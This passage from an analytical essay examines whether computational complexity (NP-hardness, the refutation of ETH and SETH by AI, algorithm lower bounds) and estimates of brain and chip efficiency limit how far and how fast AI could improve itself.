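1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the problems are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
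6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will have only small long-term consequences.
7. If that is true of each AI, it is true of all of them together.
8. So AI will make little difference in the long run.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but considers each of the first five false or questionable. The conclusion, step 8, is that AI won't matter much at all, which is broader than Naam's claim that AI wouldn't improve itself at a runaway pace.

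Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, made one version of the broader claim. He wrote that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, so people who work on them need not fear for their jobs. His examples of what AI could already do were chess and Go. Gwern points out that Go belongs to a class of problems at least as hard as NP when the board can be any size, yet AI beats every human at it.

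Mathematics has since followed the same pattern. Finding a proof of limited length is a typical NP problem, because a computer can quickly check a formal proof once it is found. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Lance Fortnow recalls a joke from 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, including P versus NP. The joke was that anyone who proved P = NP would win all seven million, because the method could find proofs for the other six. AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those six, without a proof that P = NP. Fortnow admits he had "failed to imagine" AI finding proofs itself within five years.

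### Hardest cases and ordinary ones

A problem is NP-hard because of its hardest instances. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest tour that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. The best method with a guaranteed running time takes about $2^n$ steps for $n$ cities, or about $10^{25,858}$ steps for 85,900 cities. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that researchers have nevertheless solved an instance of that size exactly. The guarantee has to cover every arrangement of cities, and the one the researchers solved was far easier than the worst.

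Satisfiability (SAT) shows the same gap. Gwern quotes results from Jussi Rintanen, who turned planning problems into SAT formulas and ran a solver on them. One problem about satellites had 19.89 million variables, and so about $10^{6,000,000}$ possible settings. The solver took 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to write out the formula, and never had to undo a choice. Practical problems like this one often have structure that a solver can exploit.

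We can't assume that ordinary instances are always easy, though. Practical SAT solvers take exponential time on some formulas. *On Super Strong ETH* studies random formulas, with the number of clauses set so that half of the formulas have a solution. Its algorithm is faster on these formulas than a leading hypothesis allowed for the hardest ones, but it still takes exponential time. Encryption also depends on problems that are hard in typical cases, since a code would be useless if only a few of its keys were hard to break. Some problems in AI research may be hard too, but they weren't chosen for their hardness, as the problems used in cryptography are.

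### Answers that are good enough

An agent can also avoid much of the work by accepting an answer that isn't perfect. For example, the World Tour is a travelling salesman problem with 1,904,711 cities. According to Gwern, by 2007 researchers had found a tour within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. (Researchers can know this without knowing the shortest tour, by proving that no tour is shorter than a certain length.) Finding the shortest tour could take an enormous amount of computation, and it would save a traveller less than five kilometres in every 10,000.

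Similarly, finding the best possible settings for a neural network is NP-hard in general, but engineers only need settings that work well, and they routinely find them through training.

For some problems, even an approximate answer is hard to guarantee. Suppose a city wants to watch every road with cameras placed at junctions, using as few cameras as possible. A simple method never uses more than twice the minimum. Researchers had shown that guaranteeing anything noticeably better would be NP-hard if the unique games conjecture was true. OpenAI's AI proved the conjecture in October 2026, according to Computational Complexity, so the limit now depends only on P ≠ NP. But this limit too applies to the worst case, and a program may come much closer to the minimum in a real city.

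People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot that is worse than a human at finding its way can follow lines painted on the floor. Similarly, an AI that couldn't predict how a complicated design would behave might choose a simpler one that it could test.

### How much larger is "slightly larger"?

Step 3 confuses how fast the work grows with how much agents differ. Suppose one agent has a million times as much computing power as another:

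- If the work grows as $n^2$, it can solve problems 1,000 times as large.
- If the work grows as $n^3$, it can solve problems 100 times as large.
- If the work grows as $2^n$, it can add only 20 to the size, whether that means going from 40 to 60 or from 1,000 to 1,020.

So step 3 is right about exponential problems if both agents use the same method. A better method can solve larger problems in the same time, even if its running time is still exponential. Decades of human research reduced the time for 3-SAT from $2^n$ steps to about $2^{0.39n}$. An agent that could manage 1,000 variables can now manage about 2,600 in the same number of steps, while running the old method on a million times more hardware would have added only 20.

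The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, argues that if P ≠ NP limits computers, it plausibly limits brains too. Machines could therefore surpass people without solving NP-hard problems in general. They would need only imperfect methods that work better than the ones people got from evolution.

### Small advantages

Steps 4 and 5 assume that slightly better performance leads to only slightly better results, which is often false in a contest because an advantage adds up over many games. Gwern calculates that Komodo, a leading chess engine in 2016, had an expected score of 94% in a single game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and, treating every game as a win or a loss, would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Smaller advantages also add up. A player who wins 55% of games wins about 84% of 101-game matches.

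Research may multiply small advantages in a different way, because its output depends on several abilities at once. If a project has seven stages, from choosing the question to checking the answer, and an AI gets 10% more through each stage than a human team, its total output is $1.1^7$, or about 1.95, times the team's.

Compounding can also be slow. An investor who beats the market by 1% a year makes a fortune on a large enough fund, as Gwern says, but takes about 70 years to have twice as much money as an ordinary investor who started with the same amount. Whether a small advantage produces rapid change depends on how often it compounds.

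Gwern also compares animals by neuron count. By the essay's figures, a fly has 250,000 neurons, a mouse 71 million, a cat 760 million and a human 86 billion. A mouse hardly seems 284 times as intelligent as a fly, so each extra neuron apparently adds less intelligence than the one before. Humans still changed the planet, which shows that diminishing returns are compatible with very large effects. But the comparison doesn't show how much intelligence a given amount of hardware will produce, because elephants have three times as many neurons as humans and didn't change the planet.

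Step 7 is also weak because software is easy to copy. Training a world-class human Go player takes more than 15 years, but anyone with enough hardware can run another copy of a trained Go program. Millions of AI workers could change an economy even if each were no better than a competent human.

### Which objections answer Naam?

Gwern writes that any one of these objections would destroy the argument. That is fair for the eight-step version, because its conclusion depends on every premise. But Naam's model doesn't include most of those premises.

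The objections about worst cases and approximate answers weaken his reasons for expecting a steep exponent, but they don't refute his argument. He cites the travelling salesman problem as an example of exponential difficulty, and practical versions of that problem are often manageable. His exponent, though, is supposed to describe the work that AI research actually takes. If designing a good enough AI of twice the ability takes four times the work, it doesn't matter that a different problem is easier than its worst case.

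The point about small advantages also fails to address Naam's argument. An AI that levelled off at four times its makers' ability might transform the economy, but Naam would still be right that no runaway occurred.

More computing power raises or removes the limit in the model. Naam's charts exclude the hardware that becomes available over time. When the exponent is 2, ten times the computing power raises the limit from 4 to 40, as the table above shows. If computing power keeps growing in proportion to the AI's ability, the limit disappears. Whenever its ability doubles, the AI then does four times as much work in the same time, which matches the extra difficulty, so each doubling takes equally long. The doublings would get faster only if computing power grew faster than ability or the exponent were below 2. Extra copies of the AI help in the same way, as long as the work can be divided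 among them.

Gwern also objects that nobody ever required "escape velocity", because an intelligence explosion need not continue forever. The important question is how far above human ability it stops. Naam therefore needs to show that improvement plateaus at a low level, which happens in the table only when difficulty rises steeply and there is little extra compute.

The conclusion therefore depends on the exponent, whose value for AI research is an assumption because no theorem gives it. Chemists' methods scale as $N^2$ or worse because of the physics of molecules, and we have no particular reason to expect the same exponent for designing minds. It could as easily be higher than 2 as lower. It has to be measured, and Naam himself published an estimate in 2026.

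### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, a pessimist could have relied on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) also ruled out methods for 3-SAT that are slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. A stronger version, SETH, applied to $k$-SAT, in which each clause has up to $k$ variables. It stated that as $k$ increases, no method can stay much faster than trying all $2^n$ settings.

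Internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic both found algorithms that refute ETH on October 16, and the companies published them ten days later. Anthropic states that its model produced the core algorithm with 14 million tokens of output, or very roughly ten million words, and no human input. As Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm works for every fixed $k$, so it refutes SETH as well. Apart from a polynomial factor, its running time is

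$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of variables. The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, because $\sqrt{\log n}$ eventually becomes much larger than $\log\log n$, but $n$ may have to be very large before the exponent is smaller than $n$. The $O$ notation omits a constant factor $C$, and the exponent is below $n$ only when $\sqrt{\log n}$ is greater than $C \log\log n$. With logarithms to base 2 and $C = 1$, this happens once $n$ exceeds 65,536, where both sides equal 4. With $C = 10$, it happens only when $n$ exceeds $10^{6,000}$.

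Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that, by the company's own analysis, Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on formulas with more than $10^{10,000}$ variables. Such formulas are far too large for any computer to store, as are those above Szeider's threshold for OpenAI's algorithm.

In practice, programs solve SAT by conflict-driven clause learning. They set variables one at a time, and whenever they reach a contradiction, they add a clause that rules out the combination of values that caused it. This method has no useful worst-case guarantee, but it works on many of the formulas that people need to solve. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat it.

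The result doesn't extend to every NP problem either, because translating a problem into a SAT formula can make it much larger. One natural translation of the travelling salesman problem uses a variable for each combination of a city and a position in the tour, so 100 cities need 10,000 variables. Trying every setting would take $2^{10,000}$ steps, while the best direct method takes about $2^{100}$. To match the direct method, the new algorithm would have to reduce the exponent by a factor of 100, but it saves far less. Fortnow notes that a similar speed-up for all of NP would need a 3-SAT algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than every fixed power of $n$, even $n^{0.01}$, and the new algorithm's exponent is still almost proportional to $n$.

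The refutation has a larger effect on what theorists can claim to know. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) gives Anthropic's count of more than 800 papers that assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis. Many of them use the assumption to show that some familiar method is close to the best possible. For example, SETH implied that no method could find the fewest changes needed to turn one string of $n$ letters into another in much less than $n^2$ steps. For two human genomes of three billion letters, $n^2$ is about $10^{19}$. That limit has lost its support, but it may still hold, because a false assumption can have true consequences.

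Researchers knew they were relying on guesses. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as SETH or the unique games conjecture, but that computer scientists probably wouldn't disprove them in the near future. Ten years later, AI proved the unique games conjecture and refuted SETH within the same month. Arguments for or against an intelligence explosion shouldn't depend on conjectures of this sort.

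### P versus NP after the refutation

P versus NP remains open. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow illustrates the problem with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Among a billion users there are more than $10^{2,000}$ groups of 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all. A proof that P ≠ NP would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every neural network of reasonable size, whatever its settings. Fortnow compares using language models on the problem to cavemen working together to reach the moon. He believes that P ≠ NP and that neither people nor machines will prove it in his lifetime.

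One reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematics in a few months, so Fortnow's confidence amounts to ruling out a proof for centuries. The reply is somewhat persuasive after the events of October, but it holds only if more of the same kind of work would solve the problem. Fortnow thinks the problem needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

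Settling whether P equals NP might not change much in practice. Fortnow points out that even if P equals NP, the algorithm could be too slow to use, like the new one for 3-SAT. Solvers and neural networks could also handle almost every problem people care about even if P differs from NP. He now has trouble naming real-world problems, apart from breaking codes, that would still need P = NP.

### AI research as a computational problem

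A complexity result needs a precisely defined problem and a measure of its size. For sorting, the size is the number of items, and for SAT it is the number of variables. AI research has no agreed problem definition or measure of size. We could describe part of the research as a search for the program that scores highest on a fixed test, but researchers also decide what to test, which experiments to run and when to give up on an idea. Some researchers have tried to prove that designing a human-like mind is intractable, and their conclusions depend on how they define that task.

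Complexity theory is more informative about individual steps within AI research, but its results need careful interpretation. Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying tables of numbers. For $n \times n$ tables, the number of steps in the textbook method grows as $n^3$. Computational Complexity reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's AI found a method that takes little more than $n^{2.25}$ steps, apart from a constant factor. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, $n^3$ is 1,000 times as large as $n^{2.25}$, but which method is faster also depends on their constant factors, which can't be determined from the exponents. If the new method's constant is 2,000 times as large as the textbook method's, the new method takes twice as long at that size. If its constant is only ten times as large, it is 100 times faster, and training AI could take much less computation.

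Hardness results can also permanently limit what any AI could do. If there is no fast way to break a code, a more intelligent machine won't find one. But the limit applies only to that task, not to the agent's larger goal. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency has read encrypted messages by stealing keys, tampering with hardware and exploiting faulty software, without solving the mathematical problem behind the code. Similarly, an AI that couldn't find the best design for its successor might make progress by using more data, copying a design that already works, or running a cheaper experiment.

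## How far are brains and today's AI from the best use of their resources?

Nobody can calculate the bounded optimum for an agent as general as a person, so researchers use the laws of physics and comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much room an AI has to improve itself. Their answers differ enormously. On one estimate, better software alone could raise effective compute by a factor of a trillion. On another view, brains are already close to the practical limits, so an AI that matched them could improve little further without more hardware.

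### A trillionfold gain from software

The figure of a trillion, or 12 orders of magnitude, comes from Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). Forethought, an organisation that researches the effects of advanced AI, describes the work as a rough note and sets aside human constraints such as regulation. Its calculation for software has three steps:

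1. A human brain performs about $10^{24}$ FLOP while learning over a lifetime.
2. Training GPT-6 would take $10^{29}$ FLOP. OpenAI hadn't released GPT-6 yet, so Forethought assumed that the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If the trained GPT-6 did as much useful work per operation as a brain, its training would be $10^5$ times less efficient than a human's. Software could then improve by at least 5 orders of magnitude.
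3. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.

The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12. Training compute rose by about four orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, so a gain of 12 would be like three more increases of that size on the same chips.

Forethought gives several reasons for thinking that software could surpass the brain. People spend only a small fraction of their time on focused study, and their study material could be much better. The brain also gets very little data for its size. It evolved through a blind search that was limited to living cells. People can coordinate only through language. Some people are also far more able than others, which suggests that the typical brain is not the best possible one.

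### Which numbers matter most?

The figure for GPT-6 now looks too high. Until GPT-4, each new GPT model used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed $10^{27}$ FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, and predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model would use more than either.

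OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of its GPT-6 models, but the size of data centres gives a rough upper limit. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives that figure per month and projects that it will more than double by the end of 2026. GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so $10^{29}$ FLOP equals 5,000 such runs. At 40 runs a month, they would take more than ten years. Even the site that Lee expects to do 225 a month by the end of 2027 would need almost two years.

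A three-month run at 40 a month comes to $2.4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. OpenAI could have used several data centres or less precise arithmetic, so the total might be a few times higher, but $10^{27}$ to $10^{28}$ is more plausible than $10^{29}$. If GPT-6 is as capable as Forethought assumed, today's software is one or two orders of magnitude closer to the limit than the estimate implies.

The figure for the brain is also uncertain. A total of $10^{24}$ FLOP is $10^{15}$ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence on the brain's computing speed for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He concluded that $10^{15}$ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and that more than $10^{21}$ was unlikely to be needed. Estimates based on the activity of neurons and synapses,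 the connections between neurons, mostly fell between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$. The range is wide because nobody knows how much of a neuron's chemistry matters to its computation. Faithfully modelling a signal crossing a synapse might take one multiplication or hundreds of operations.

The largest uncertainty is in step 3. Forethought took the range of 4 to 10 from Davidson and Houlden, who had asked various people to guess how far efficiency could rise above the brain's and considered the results especially speculative. More than half of the 12 orders of magnitude therefore comes from the midpoint of a range of guesses. The table shows how much each input could change the total:

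| Input | Forethought's value | Alternative values | Change in the total of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime learning | $10^{24}$ FLOP | $10^{22}$ to $10^{26}$ | +2 to −2 |
| Training of GPT-6 | $10^{29}$ FLOP | $10^{27}$ to $10^{28}$ | −2 to −1 |
| Gains beyond the brain | 7 orders of magnitude | 4 to 10 | −3 to +3 |

With the least favourable values, 5 orders of magnitude remain, and with the most favourable, 16. Even 5 is more than the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

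Even the low figure depends on the assumption that a trained model and a person have learned similar amounts. Today's models store far more facts than any one person does, so it may be fairer to compare them with a group of specialists. A thousand people learning separately would use $10^{27}$ FLOP, about the low estimate for GPT-6, and the gap in step 2 would disappear. A thousand is probably too many, because specialists share much of what they learn. But people still learn some things from far fewer examples than AI needs, so a single number can't fully describe the gap between brains and AI.

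### Landauer's limit

For chips, physics provides a firmer limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

$$E_{\min} = kT \ln 2$$

Here $T$ is the temperature of the surroundings and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Erasing a bit means setting a memory cell to 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1. The laws of physics preserve information, so the difference between the two earlier states has to pass into the surroundings as heat. At room temperature the minimum is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most about $3 \times 10^{20}$ bits.

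To turn this into a limit on arithmetic, Forethought considers an operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one. If the chip keeps only the output, it goes from 16 bits to 8, so it erases 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP per joule. Today's chips reach about $10^{13}$, which is about 6.5 orders of magnitude below the limit.

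Chips of the current type could provide only about two of these orders of magnitude, a factor of 200, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Forethought uses. The rest would require new technology. Reversible computers, which keep enough information to undo each step and so avoid erasing bits, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit.

The third part of the estimate is the number of chips, which Forethought measures by the energy available to run them. Data centres use 1–1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for 10–20% of that, so AI chips use 0.1–0.3%. Their share could perhaps rise 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy the economy captures about 3,000-fold. Together these increases would allow 300,000 times as much power for AI, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's energy from space would add about nine more orders of magnitude.

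Forethought rounds the gains from chip technology and Earth-based production down to 6 and 5. Adding them to the 12 from software gives these totals:

| What AI improves | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | 12 |
| Software and chip technology | 18 |
| Software, chip technology and chip production on Earth | 23 |
| All of these, with chip production using all the sun's energy | 32 |

These are estimates of what physics permits, and Forethought notes that progress could slow long before it reaches them. The chip figures are more reliable than the software figure because they are based on measured quantities and a physical law. But they are less relevant to a fast explosion, since new kinds of chip and thousands of times more solar power would take years to build.

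### The case that the brain is already efficient

If the brain performs $10^{15}$ operations a second on about 10 watts, it gets $10^{14}$ operations from each joule. That is ten times as many as today's chips get, but more than five orders of magnitude below the limit Forethought calculates. Jacob Cannell's LessWrong essay *Brain Efficiency* argues that this gap is mostly an illusion. It concludes that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine can be with the same energy, cooling and experience.

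He cares about this because it affects the speed of an intelligence explosion. If the brain is 6 orders of magnitude from the practical limits, hardware can keep improving by about that much after AI matches human ability. If the brain is close to those limits, engineers will have used up most of the possible gains by the time they match it.

Cannell considers Landauer's limit, the minimum energy for a switch, far too low for a useful machine. A switch that uses only this minimum, about 0.02 electronvolts, gives the wrong result 49% of the time. At 0.1 electronvolts the error rate is about 1%. Reliable switching takes around 1 electronvolt, or 50 times the minimum.

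Synapses need even more energy. They represent numbers by the strength of a signal, which depends on how many charged particles cross a membrane. With only a few particles, random variation would make similar numbers indistinguishable. Cannell calculates that a multiplication with 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles and thousands of electronvolts of energy. He estimates that the brain performs $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synaptic operations a second, from about $2 \times 10^{14}$ synapses that are each active once every two seconds. At that rate, the synapses would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt. Sending signals along the brain's wiring needs about as much again, so the minimum is not far below the 10 watts he assumes the brain uses.

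The brain's power use hardly changes with mental effort, so it is reasonable to treat it as a fixed budget. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) describes a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, which found that the brain uses only about 5% more energy during demanding tasks than at rest.

Limits on cooling and power may help explain the brain's large size and slow speed. Cannell thinks its radius is perhaps ten times larger than strictly necessary. But a brain with a tenth of the radius and the same power would have only a hundredth of the surface area to lose heat from. Without active cooling, its temperature would settle near 1,180 kelvin, or 900 °C. Neurons are about a million times slower than computer chips, since they fire at most about 1,000 times a second. Running the same circuits a million times faster would take 10 million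 watts instead of 10. Cannell argues that a machine limited to 10 watts does better with a large memory and a slow clock than with a small memory and a fast one, partly because a learner has to store what it has experienced.

Cannell extends the argument to the brain's algorithms. People recognise complicated scenes in between a tenth of a second and a second. Each step between brain areas takes about 10 milliseconds, so recognition needs only a dozen to a hundred steps, which he considers near the minimum. The early layers of artificial networks trained on natural images also tend to develop the same features as the part of the brain that first processes vision. He takes this as evidence that evolution and engineers have both arrived at a good solution.

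Cannell compares how much experience people and AI systems need to learn. AlphaZero matched human champions at Go after about 40,000 games, roughly as many as a professional plays in a career, though it evaluated many more imaginary positions per move than a person does. The brain seems to need far less experience to learn language. A person takes in perhaps 10 billion words in 64 years, while GPT-3 trained on about 100 billion, and Cannell estimated that a GPT model would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to match human performance.

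Cannell also has a theoretical argument. If a machine's memory can hold $M$ possible models of the world, the machine can test at most about $M$ of them at each step. A search through evenly scattered models then gives the kind of slow, steady improvement that AI researchers observe, and he concludes that brains and neural networks are both in the best broad class of learners. But two learners in the same class can differ by a constant factor of a million. The argument also assumes that good models are scattered evenly, and a learner that could narrow its search to likelier places could do much better.

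### Replies to Cannell

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply posted on the same forum, disputes each step of the energy calculation. A reliable switch does need more energy to hold a bit, but a well-designed machine could recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. The laws of physics don't require analog signals, and a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers needs less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analog one. Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

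Cannell answered that all conventional computers, like brains, lose the energy that holds each bit, and that the short wires inside chips lose energy too. Optical signals could avoid the loss, but the components are too big for such short distances. Superconductors, which carry current without resistance, seemed even less practical to him. He conceded that he should have written "limits for conventional computation". The complaint in the reply about his original wording was fair, because a better method could overcome a practical limit but not a law of physics.

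The two sides are closer on hardware than they seem. Cannell estimates that 2021 chips were within one or two orders of magnitude of the limits for their type, and Forethought uses an estimate of about two orders of magnitude. They disagree about whether anyone, including a very capable AI, could soon make a different type of computer work.

A 10-watt budget matters much more to an animal that has to find its own food than to an AI company. Cannell calculated that ten megawatts could run a brain-like machine a million times faster than a brain. That is a modest amount of power for a data centre, although cooling such a small object would be impossible. An AI company could instead spread the computation over many chips. Cannell estimated that about 1,000 graphics chips could run about 1,000 brain-sized agents, and that hardware as efficient as the brain could eventually support a trillion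 of them. So even if he is right about efficiency, AI could far surpass humanity in total thinking once enough chips had been made.

We can infer little about software from the efficiency of the brain's hardware. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* doubted that hardware was the right starting point and proposed starting from algorithms that match the brain's ability. Another critic pointed out that Cannell's evidence about software covered vision and current AI systems but not general reasoning. Cannell accepted that his software argument was "softer and less quantitative" and pointed to his past predictions, such as the success of larger neural networks. Those predictions support his view that brain-like learning works well, but they don't rule out a better method.

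His essay also leaves out methods people learn, such as the procedures of science. He agrees that the case against the brain is strong for recent tasks such as multiplying large numbers.

### Algorithms with a proved limit

For some single tasks, mathematicians can prove how far an algorithm is from the best possible one. Sorting is the classic example. A list of $n$ names can start in any of $n!$ orders, where $n! = n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$. Each comparison of two names has two possible results, so $k$ comparisons can distinguish at most $2^k$ orders. An algorithm that sorts by comparing names therefore needs at least $\log_2(n!)$ comparisons in the worst case. For 1,000 names, that is 8,530. Merge sort, a standard method, never needs more than 8,977, so no algorithm that sorts by comparing names can improve on merge sort's worst case by more than about 5%.

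Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, looked for such patterns across computer science by tracing the history of 113 families of algorithms through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. The algorithms in each family find exact solutions to the same problem. Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved enormously, often because a polynomial-time algorithm replaced an exponential-time one. In 1971, for example, the time needed to solve one problem about arranging data for quick searching fell from exponential to about $n^3$ steps and then, later that year, to about $n \log n$.

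A lack of progress can mean that an algorithm is already optimal, that the problem is hard or that few people have worked on it. A later survey of lower bounds by Liu and colleagues helps to separate these cases. It found that 64% of the algorithms were already optimal apart from constant factors (reported in Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025, *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*). For these problems, an AI could still find a smaller constant or a good approximate method, but not a method whose advantage keeps growing with the size of the input. The other 36% may or may not have room for improvement.

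The surveys cover well-defined textbook problems, which researchers have studied for decades. We can infer little from them about how close AI training methods are to optimal, because nobody has proved a useful lower bound for those methods.

Methods for matrix multiplication could still be improved after decades of work. The textbook method multiplies two $4 \times 4$ tables with 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs 49 when applied twice. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a method that needs 48 for tables of complex numbers. AlphaEvolve is a system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests select the best.

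The saving of one multiplication in 49 compounds for larger tables, because a larger table can be treated as a $4 \times 4$ table of blocks, and each block can be divided the same way. For tables with 4,096 rows, the total saving is about 12%. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 multiplications, but this kind of search can't rule out a method that uses 47.

For very large tables, no method can take fewer than about $n^2$ steps, because the answer has $n^2$ entries. With 10,000 rows, this minimum is only about a tenth of the $n^{2.25}$ steps taken by the method OpenAI's AI found, ignoring constant factors. An earlier family of fast methods had such large constant factors that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation. In most other families whose steps they could count, they found that newer algorithms did not have larger constant factors.

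### The cheapest way to connect a network

Suppose a company knows the cost of every possible cable link between a group of towns and wants to connect them all as cheaply as possible. The cheapest set of links that does this is called a minimum spanning tree. If there are $m$ possible links, any algorithm that finds the tree must in general make at least $m/2$ comparisons, because each comparison covers only two links and every link must be compared at least once, unless some towns would be cut off without it. Any other link that was never compared could be the cheapest, and so belong in the tree, or the most expensive, and so not belong.

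For decades, nobody could prove that an algorithm that makes no random choices could finish in a number of steps proportional to $m$. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026) proved it in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. No future algorithm can be faster than theirs by more than a constant factor. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers as saying that a model called 6.2 Astra generated the main ideas, which they then verified and simplified.

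The AI solved a famous problem, but the known methods were already very close to the optimum, so there was almost nothing left to gain in practice. The best earlier bound was larger by a slowly growing factor that stays below 5 for any network a computer could store. An algorithm that makes random choices had already achieved linear time.

One of those methods was already optimal. *An Optimal Minimum Spanning Tree Algorithm* (Pettie and Ramachandran, 1999) proved that its algorithm's running time is within a constant factor of the smallest possible number of comparisons, although that number was unknown. The new result shows that the number is proportional to $m$, so the algorithm runs in linear time, which no one had been able to prove for 27 years. So a program can be close to optimal long before anyone knows what the optimum is.

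A constant factor can still be large. Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, reports that the first explicit bound after the breakthrough was $944m$ comparisons. Zadeh reduces it to $5.824m$, a factor of about 160, though a theorist would call both methods equally optimal. Zadeh also proves that some large networks need more than $1.641m$ comparisons, so a future algorithm could reduce the worst-case number by a factor of at most 3.55. These figures leave out the other work a computer does between comparisons.

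Zadeh explains the idea behind the lower bound with six towns, split into two groups of three, and all 15 possible links between them. The links inside one group are the cheapest, those inside the other are the next cheapest, and the nine links between the groups are the most expensive. The best tree then leaves out the most expensive link in each group and includes the cheapest link between the groups. Finding the most expensive of the three links in each group takes two comparisons, and finding the cheapest of the nine between groups takes eight, for a total of 12. Each comparison can go either way, so the algorithm needs at least $2^{12}$ possible sequences of results.

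There are ten ways to divide the towns, and the final tree shows which one applies, so no two divisions can share a sequence. The algorithm therefore needs at least $10 \times 2^{12} = 40{,}960$ sequences. Fifteen comparisons can produce only $2^{15} = 32{,}768$, so some set of costs requires at least 16 comparisons, which is more than one per link.

### Why optimal parts don't make an optimal agent

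A program made entirely of optimal algorithms can still be far from optimal. Suppose a program finds the cheapest of 1,000 items by sorting them all by price and taking the first. With merge sort, this can take nearly 9,000 comparisons, and no other method of sorting by comparisons can guarantee many fewer. But a program that goes through the list once and keeps track of the cheapest item so far needs only 999. The first program can therefore make about nine times as many comparisons as necessary, even though its sorting is nearly optimal, because finding the cheapest item doesn't require putting the others in order.

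A lower bound for matrix multiplication applies to multiplying two given matrices, not to how many multiplications a neural network needs to learn a language. If a better training method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the multiplications, training takes a tenth of the computing time, even though each multiplication takes as long as before.

Improving one part of a system can also have little effect on the whole. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made an important matrix routine in Gemini 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's training time by only 1%.

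The parts of an agent also compete for resources. In 17% of the problems that Rome and colleagues surveyed, no known algorithm is best in both time and memory. For these problems, the best choice depends on the machine and on what else it has to store. An agent that used the fastest algorithm for every task might run out of memory, while a slower algorithm in one part could leave enough memory for a much faster one elsewhere. Deadlines can also change which algorithm is best, as in the earlier example where the more accurate method scored worse than the quick one.

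Russell and Subramanian's universal programs are an exception, combining the best program for each deadline into one that needs a machine at most four times faster to match them. The guarantee holds because the agent answers one question at a time using a fixed set of methods, so the designer already knows how the parts fit together. Nobody has a comparable theorem for an agent that chooses its own questions and methods.

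Cannell's argument about the brain has the same problem. He infers from the efficiency of the brain's circuits at vision that they are efficient in general, because the areas used for vision and for other kinds of thinking seem to share one learning system. But our ancestors depended on sight for hundreds of millions of years, and a system that learns to see with almost no wasted steps may still be poor at designing experiments or writing programs. His exception for recent tasks such as long multiplication could apply equally to AI research, which people have been doing for less than a century.

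## How hard is it to find a better program?

Forethought's estimate allows for software to become a trillion times more efficient, but someone has to find the better programs. The bounded optimum is the best score that any program can reach on a given machine. It depends only on which programs exist, and a program can exist even if nobody has a practical way to find it.

### Counting and judging candidates

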